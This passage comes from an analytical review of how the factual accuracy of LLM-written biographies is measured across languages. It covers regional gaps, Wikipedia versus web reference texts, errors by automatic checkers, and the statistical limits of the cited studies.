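| Korean | 48.1 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 47.6 | 20.8 |
| Chinese | 45.3 | 50.2 | 47.9 | 51.4 | 23.0 |

Shafayat and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is more accurate about North America and Europe. American leaders have the highest average score in six of the nine languages, but the evidence for Europe is much weaker. European leaders have the lowest average in French and Korean and tie for the lowest in English.

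In English, the gap between American and African leaders is 2.5 points. The standard deviation must describe the spread of individual biographies, because the continental averages are far closer together than 8.6 points. If scores vary equally within each continent and the biographies are independent, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{8.6^2}{20} + \frac{8.6^2}{20}} \approx 2.7 \text{ points}$$

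The gap is smaller than its standard error, so a different choice of leaders could easily remove or reverse it. On the same assumptions, even the widest gap in each row is less than two standard errors. The largest by this measure is 1.9, in Swahili, where African leaders score higher than Asian ones. The same 80 people appear in each language, so America's lead in six languages doesn't amount to six separate findings. One unusually well-documented president can raise the American average in all nine languages.

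Shafayat and colleagues also counted how many of the 20 highest-scoring leaders in each language came from each continent. Americans and Europeans dominated in almost every language, although African leaders were the most numerous in Arabic. Half of the 80 leaders come from America and Europe, so about ten of each top 20 would be American or European by chance. The count also leaves out the other 60 biographies, where a regional disadvantage would be most visible.

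The results for smaller regions suggest that models do better on the area where a language is spoken. In Chinese, GPT-4 produced the most correct facts about Eastern Asia, and in English it did best on North America. But the sample for Eastern Asia includes only Xi Jinping, Shinzo Abe and Park Geun-hye, and the one for North America only Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau. With so few people, it is impossible to separate the effect of the region from the fame of its leaders.

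The regional comparison has other problems. "America" includes the leaders of Australia and New Zealand, and 16 of its 20 leaders come from Latin America and the Caribbean, so a high average is weak evidence about North America. Each country has only one representative, who isn't always its best-known politician. Germany's is President Joachim Gauck, not Chancellor Angela Merkel. English Wikipedia is the only reference text, and it may cover some leaders less fully than others.

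Other tests give better reason to suspect a regional gap, although they don't use biographies. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) tested models on 600 statements, 100 from each of six regions, and every model judged those from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South. In *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts, models did worst on African and Asian topics and best on the Americas and Europe. North American topics make up 78% of that benchmark, so the results for other regions come from far fewer questions.

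*Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) found more fabricated answers about the Global North than about the Global South in all four models it tested. The questions asked for national statistics such as patent counts, and the scoring required less precision when the true value was small, which was more often the case for countries in the Global South. The scoring may therefore explain the reversed pattern.

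A convincing test with biographies would need about 95 leaders per continent instead of 20, enough for a 2.5-point gap in English to reach twice its standard error. It would also need people of similar fame in each region. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) controls the popularity of its subjects in this way, and Kim and colleagues compared local with international figures using human labels.

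## How the reference text and the automatic checker change the score

The same biographies can score more than 30 points higher or lower depending on the reference text or the automatic checker. Kim and colleagues found this with biographies that GPT-4 and Gemini Pro wrote in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali in early 2024. For GPT-4's Bengali biographies, native speakers could confirm 61% of the facts from Bengali Wikipedia pages and 97.5% from the open web. Automatic checkers using the same Wikipedia pages gave scores between 53% and 92%.

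### Human scores with Wikipedia and with the web

Kim and colleagues hired two native speakers per language and gave them the labelling instructions from the original English study. The annotators agreed well, with a kappa between 0.73 and 0.80 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They checked the facts in biographies of 32 people per language against the person's Wikipedia page in that language, and also against anything they could find on the web. The table gives the percentage of facts they could confirm.

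| Subject model and reference text | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one native Wikipedia page | 88.4 | 81.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4, open web | 97.3 | 90.5 | 97.5 |
| Gemini Pro, one native Wikipedia page | 75.3 | 60.9 | 57.8 |
| Gemini Pro, open web | 82.9 | 69.2 | 82.0 |

The paper also prints a second set of these scores with small differences, such as 60.2% instead of 61.2% for GPT-4 in Bengali.

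GPT-4 scores 27 points lower in Bengali than in Spanish when the reference text is Wikipedia. The gap disappears when the reference text is the web, because about 36 of every 100 facts in the Bengali biographies are true but missing from the person's Bengali Wikipedia page, compared with nine of every 100 in Spanish. Searching the rest of each language's Wikipedia raises GPT-4's score by less than half a point in Bengali, three points in Spanish and five in Arabic.

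The Bengali pages contained 277 facts on average, against 392 for the Spanish pages, so they weren't extremely short. They may have covered different facts from the ones GPT-4 mentioned, which it had probably learned largely from text in other languages.

The effect may be smaller for biographies of other people. In a larger sample of 100 people per language, GPT-4 scored 72.0% in Bengali and 82.9% in Spanish against one native page, a gap of 11 points compared with 27 in the smaller sample. Kim and colleagues don't report web-based scores for the larger sample.

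The choice of reference text also affects scores for English biographies. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) re-checked English biographies with the same checker but against Wikipedia instead of the web. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported, and precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that produced long answers.

### Biographies left out of the score

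Kim and colleagues scored only the biographies they judged relevant, so the web-based scores don't show that GPT-4 was as reliable in Bengali as in Spanish. The next table shows what GPT-4 did when asked about the 100 people in each language.

| GPT-4's response | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant biography | 72 | 63 | 68 |
| Irrelevant biography | 1 | 8 | 29 |
| Declined to answer | 27 | 29 | 3 |

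"Irrelevant" here describes a whole biography, presumably one that isn't about the person requested. When GPT-4 couldn't write a relevant biography, it usually declined in Spanish but wrote an irrelevant one in Bengali. As a result, 30% of the biographies it wrote in Bengali were irrelevant, compared with about 1% in Spanish. Gemini Pro wrote 27 irrelevant biographies in Spanish, 37 in Arabic and 40 in Bengali.

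Counting irrelevant biographies as zero brings the gap back. GPT-4's web-based score in Bengali becomes

$$97.5\% \times \frac{68}{68 + 29} \approx 68\%$$

and its Spanish score becomes about 96%. This is only a rough estimate, because it applies the scores of the 32 people to the response rates of the 100, and an irrelevant biography may still contain some true statements. GPT-4's relevant biographies were also shorter in Bengali, with 46 facts on average against 81 in Spanish.

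### Local and international figures

The best Wikipedia edition to use as the reference text depends on the person. Kim and colleagues divided the 32 people in each language into local and international figures, and split each group into popular and less popular ones. "Local" meant Spain and South America for Spanish, the Arab world for Arabic and the Indian region for Bengali. They compared labels based on the native and English Wikipedia pages with labels based on the web.

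For popular local figures, the Spanish and Arabic pages gave more accurate labels than the English ones. English pages were better for less popular international figures in Spanish and for all international figures in Arabic. In Bengali, English pages were better for every group, but the labels they gave were still less accurate for local figures than for international ones. If the groups were equal in size, each had only eight people, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

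Using English Wikipedia for everyone, as Multi-FAct does, can therefore put local figures at a disadvantage. Song and colleagues compared the English Wikipedia biographies of 300 women with their French, Chinese or Azerbaijani versions, and found that the English page fully covered only 13.9% of the claims in the other version. They deliberately favoured women whose non-English page was longer, so the typical share is probably higher.

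### Translated and combined Wikipedias

Shafayat and colleagues tested whether other Wikipedia editions could replace the English one as the reference text. They took 157 people from the original FActScore study and used GPT-3.5 to translate their articles from eight languages into English. The scores were closest to the human ones with the French, Spanish and German articles and furthest from them with the Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic articles. The error fell roughly linearly as the articles got longer.

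To test whether this also held for long articles, they picked 100 people per language from those with the longest pages. Even these pages were much shorter than the English ones about the same people. After translation, the Spanish articles averaged 3,354 words, compared with 6,896 for the English ones, and the Swahili articles averaged 866, compared with 5,003. Longer articles again gave scores closer to those based on English Wikipedia.

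Combining editions also reduced the error. With all the Asian-language editions together, the error was about 20 points, lower than with any one of them and close to the error with a single European edition. Combining the European editions, or all editions except English, brought the error close to zero.

The human labels in these tests were based on English Wikipedia, so the tests measure how closely labels based on other editions match those based on the English one. They don't show which edition is best for identifying true statements, and a true fact found only in a Korean article would count against the Korean edition. Combining editions also doesn't help when the subject of a biography has only one short article.

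Shafayat and colleagues didn't deal with contradictions between editions either. Song and colleagues' classifier marked 11.4% of the non-English claims as conflicting with the English page, although some of these may not be real conflicts. For example, one page may mention a Stanford master's degree and another a Stanford doctorate, and both can be true.

Chataigner and colleagues saw scores drop when they switched from English to native-language Wikipedia. The lack of detail in native-language pages may also explain part of this drop, along with the change in the language of checking.

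### Errors in splitting and searching

The first errors arise when a model splits the biography into atomic facts. Kim and colleagues counted the mistakes that three models made on 175 to 192 sentences per language.

| Model | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-7B, fine-tuned | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

The numbers are errors per sentence. In Spanish, GPT-3.5 mostly failed to split facts far enough or left out details. In Bengali it did both more often, and it also produced 19 facts that misstated the original sentence. Misstatements are the most harmful errors because the subject model can lose points for something it never wrote. After training on 42,000 examples translated from English, Gemma, a small open model, showed no such decline in Bengali, so the weakness isn't inherent to the language.

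More recent results are mixed. Song and colleagues counted an extracted claim as a match only if it had exactly the same content as a human's claim. Their best extractor, Claimify running on GPT-5.1, reached an F1 of 66.8 in Azerbaijani, compared with 72 to 74 in English, French and Chinese. Their FActScore-style extractor did best in Azerbaijani, with 39.5 against 27.8 in English. The human annotators also agreed with one another least in Azerbaijani, which may have lowered Claimify's score there. With one of three models, Song and colleagues' claim-based method for expanding English biographies did worse than plain translation in Azerbaijani, and they suspect that missed claims were the reason.

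The retriever is the next source of error. As the translation tests showed, its recall was much lower in Bengali than in English. An earlier version of Kim and colleagues' paper defines recall unusually, as the share of passages chosen by the original English retriever that the multilingual one also finds. The English retriever's top-ranked passage was among the multilingual retriever's five choices 86% of the time in English and only 52% of the time in Bengali. The recall of BM25, an older method based on matching words, fell less, from 67.0% in English to 61.8% in Bengali.

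### Checkers that err in opposite directions

Kim and colleagues then had four models label the same facts, using passages from the native Wikipedia page. The table shows the resulting scores for GPT-4's biographies as percentages.

| Checker | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali | Spanish minus Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 88.4 | 81.9 | 61.2 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.7 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 0.0 |
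| GPT-3.5 | 90.9 | 88.9 | 71.1 | 19.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 84.4 | 78.5 | 59.5 | 24.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 72.8 | 73.7 | 53.0 | 19.8 |

With GPT-4 as the checker, there is no gap between the Spanish and Bengali scores, but with Mistral the gap is 25 points. Mistral's Bengali score is the closest to the native speakers' score here, but on Gemini's Bengali biographies it was 13 points too low, while GPT-3.5's was almost exactly right. No checker was reliable for both subject models in all three languages.

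GPT-4 marked too many facts as supported because it used information from its training, not just the reference page. Kim and colleagues examined 180 cases in which its labels differed from the native speakers'. In 100 of them, it had accepted a fact that was true but not on the page. One was that Trygve Lie, the first UN secretary-general, tried to promote peace, which English Wikipedia supports but the Spanish page doesn't mention. In another 23, it had accepted a claim with no support anywhere.

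GPT-4 is therefore poor at judging whether a page supports a fact, but sometimes better at judging whether the fact is true. Its score of 91.7% for Bengali is 30 points above the human score based on the page and only six points below the human score based on the web. But without the passages, its agreement with the web-based labels on Gemini's Arabic biographies fell from 85.9% to 75.3%, mainly because it labeled too many false facts as true.

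Gemini Pro kept more closely to the passages it received, so it was too strict when they were incomplete. In 33 of its 180 disagreements with the native speakers, the retriever had missed the relevant passage. In another 32, the information was in a table or infobox that was lost when the page was converted to plain text. This loss led Gemini to reject a true statement about the tennis player Margaret Court's first major title.

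Newer checkers also make mistakes. Srey and colleagues' two annotators, who could search the web, agreed with each other on 88% of the English claims, while GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with them 12 points less often. On the German claims, the annotators agreed with each other 89% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with them 86% of the time. The weaker result in English is surprising, but each comparison covered only eight biographies, and the annotators read the German claims in translation.

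### Three remedies

Kim and colleagues gave the checker, Gemini Pro, more information in three ways. They increased the number of Wikipedia passages from 8 to 20, let Gemini search Google, or added background text that GPT-4 wrote from memory. The table gives the percentage of labels on Gemini's biographies that matched the web-based human labels. The last row, calculated from the human scores, gives the percentage that would match if a checker accepted every fact.

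| Information given to the checker | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Wikipedia passages | 74.3 | 77.9 | 60.6 |
| 20 Wikipedia passages | 77.3 | 79.9 | 69.1 |
| Google search | 83.2 | 80.3 | 86.8 |
| Wikipedia and GPT-4's text | 84.6 | 83.6 | 74.8 |
| None; accept every fact | 82.9 | 69.2 | 82.0 |

Google search helped most in Bengali, where it raised accuracy by 26 points. Nearly all of this gain came from Gemini rejecting fewer true facts, 12% with Google compared with 47% with eight Wikipedia passages. But it also accepted more false facts, 19% instead of 3%.

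The gains look less impressive when compared with the last row. Most of the facts were true, so a checker that accepted everything would score 82.0% in Bengali, only five points below Google search. For GPT-4's Bengali biographies, accepting everything would beat Google search by 97.5% to 87.8%. Accuracy therefore doesn't show well whether a checker can find the few errors in a mostly correct text, which matters more as models improve.

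The risk of using Google search is clearest in Arabic, where it improved accuracy by only two points and the share of false facts that Gemini accepted rose from about 15% to 37%. GPT-4's unverified text raised accuracy in Arabic by almost six points while adding few wrongly accepted facts. In Bengali, GPT-4's text raised accuracy by 14 points, compared with 26 for Google search, probably because GPT-4 supplied less of the missing information than the web did.

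### Ranking models and comparing languages

Kim and colleagues conclude that the procedure can rank models within one language but can't compare a model's precision across languages. To test this, they translated the facts from the original English study and the Wikipedia articles into eight languages. Two open models, Mistral and BLOOMZ, then checked the facts in each language.

The subject models ranked in much the same order in every language, but their scores varied by language. Since the facts were translations of one another, the true scores should have been the same, and the differences must have come from the translation, the retriever or the checker. Stronger checkers were also inconsistent. Across the languages tested, Gemini gave two versions of the same fact the same label 88% of the time on average, and GPT-3.5 did so 85% of the time.

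Rankings within a language are more reliable than comparisons between languages, but a poor reference text can still distort them. In Bengali, GPT-4 led Gemini by more than 15 points when the reference text was the web, but by only about three when it was the Bengali Wikipedia page. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, replacing the web with Wikipedia reversed some rankings in English. Two methods for making a model more factual scored below the unmodified model on the web-based test and above it on the Wikipedia-based one, though the advantage was statistically significant for only one method.

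These problems also affect *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, a newer comparison that covers 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models instead of people. The table gives the percentage of facts in GPT-5's answers that the checker found supported when it could use only the subject's own Wikipedia page and when it could also use pages found by a Wikipedia search.

| Topic | English, own page | English, with search | Chinese, own page | Chinese, with search |
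|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 55 | 56 | 38 | 20 |
| Disasters | 66 | 63 | 40 | 18 |
| Cars | 67 | 61 | 42 | 30 |

Two smaller models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, also scored lower in Chinese on all three topics. But the tests in the two languages used different checkers and Wikipedia editions, and the Chinese test included only subjects with a Chinese page.

A check of the Chinese procedure suggests that scoring error causes part of the gap. On the original FActScore data, translated into Chinese, the procedure gave an average score of 53.9%, compared with 61.7% from human annotators. An error of 7.8 points would account for 30% to 46% of GPT-5's gap, depending on the topic. The true error may be larger, because the check used translated English pages and didn't measure the effect of using Chinese pages, which contain less information.

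The extra pages roughly halved GPT-5's Chinese scores for rivers and disasters, although they should have made facts easier to confirm. The checker received only five paragraphs per fact, so irrelevant paragraphs from the new pages probably displaced useful ones. Kim and colleagues' checker improved with more Wikipedia text because they increased the number of passages it received.

The study found no clear regional pattern. In English, GPT-5 was most accurate about American rivers and cars, but it did better on African disasters (78%) than on American ones (66%). The dataset contains only 18 African disasters and no African cars, so it provides little evidence about Africa.
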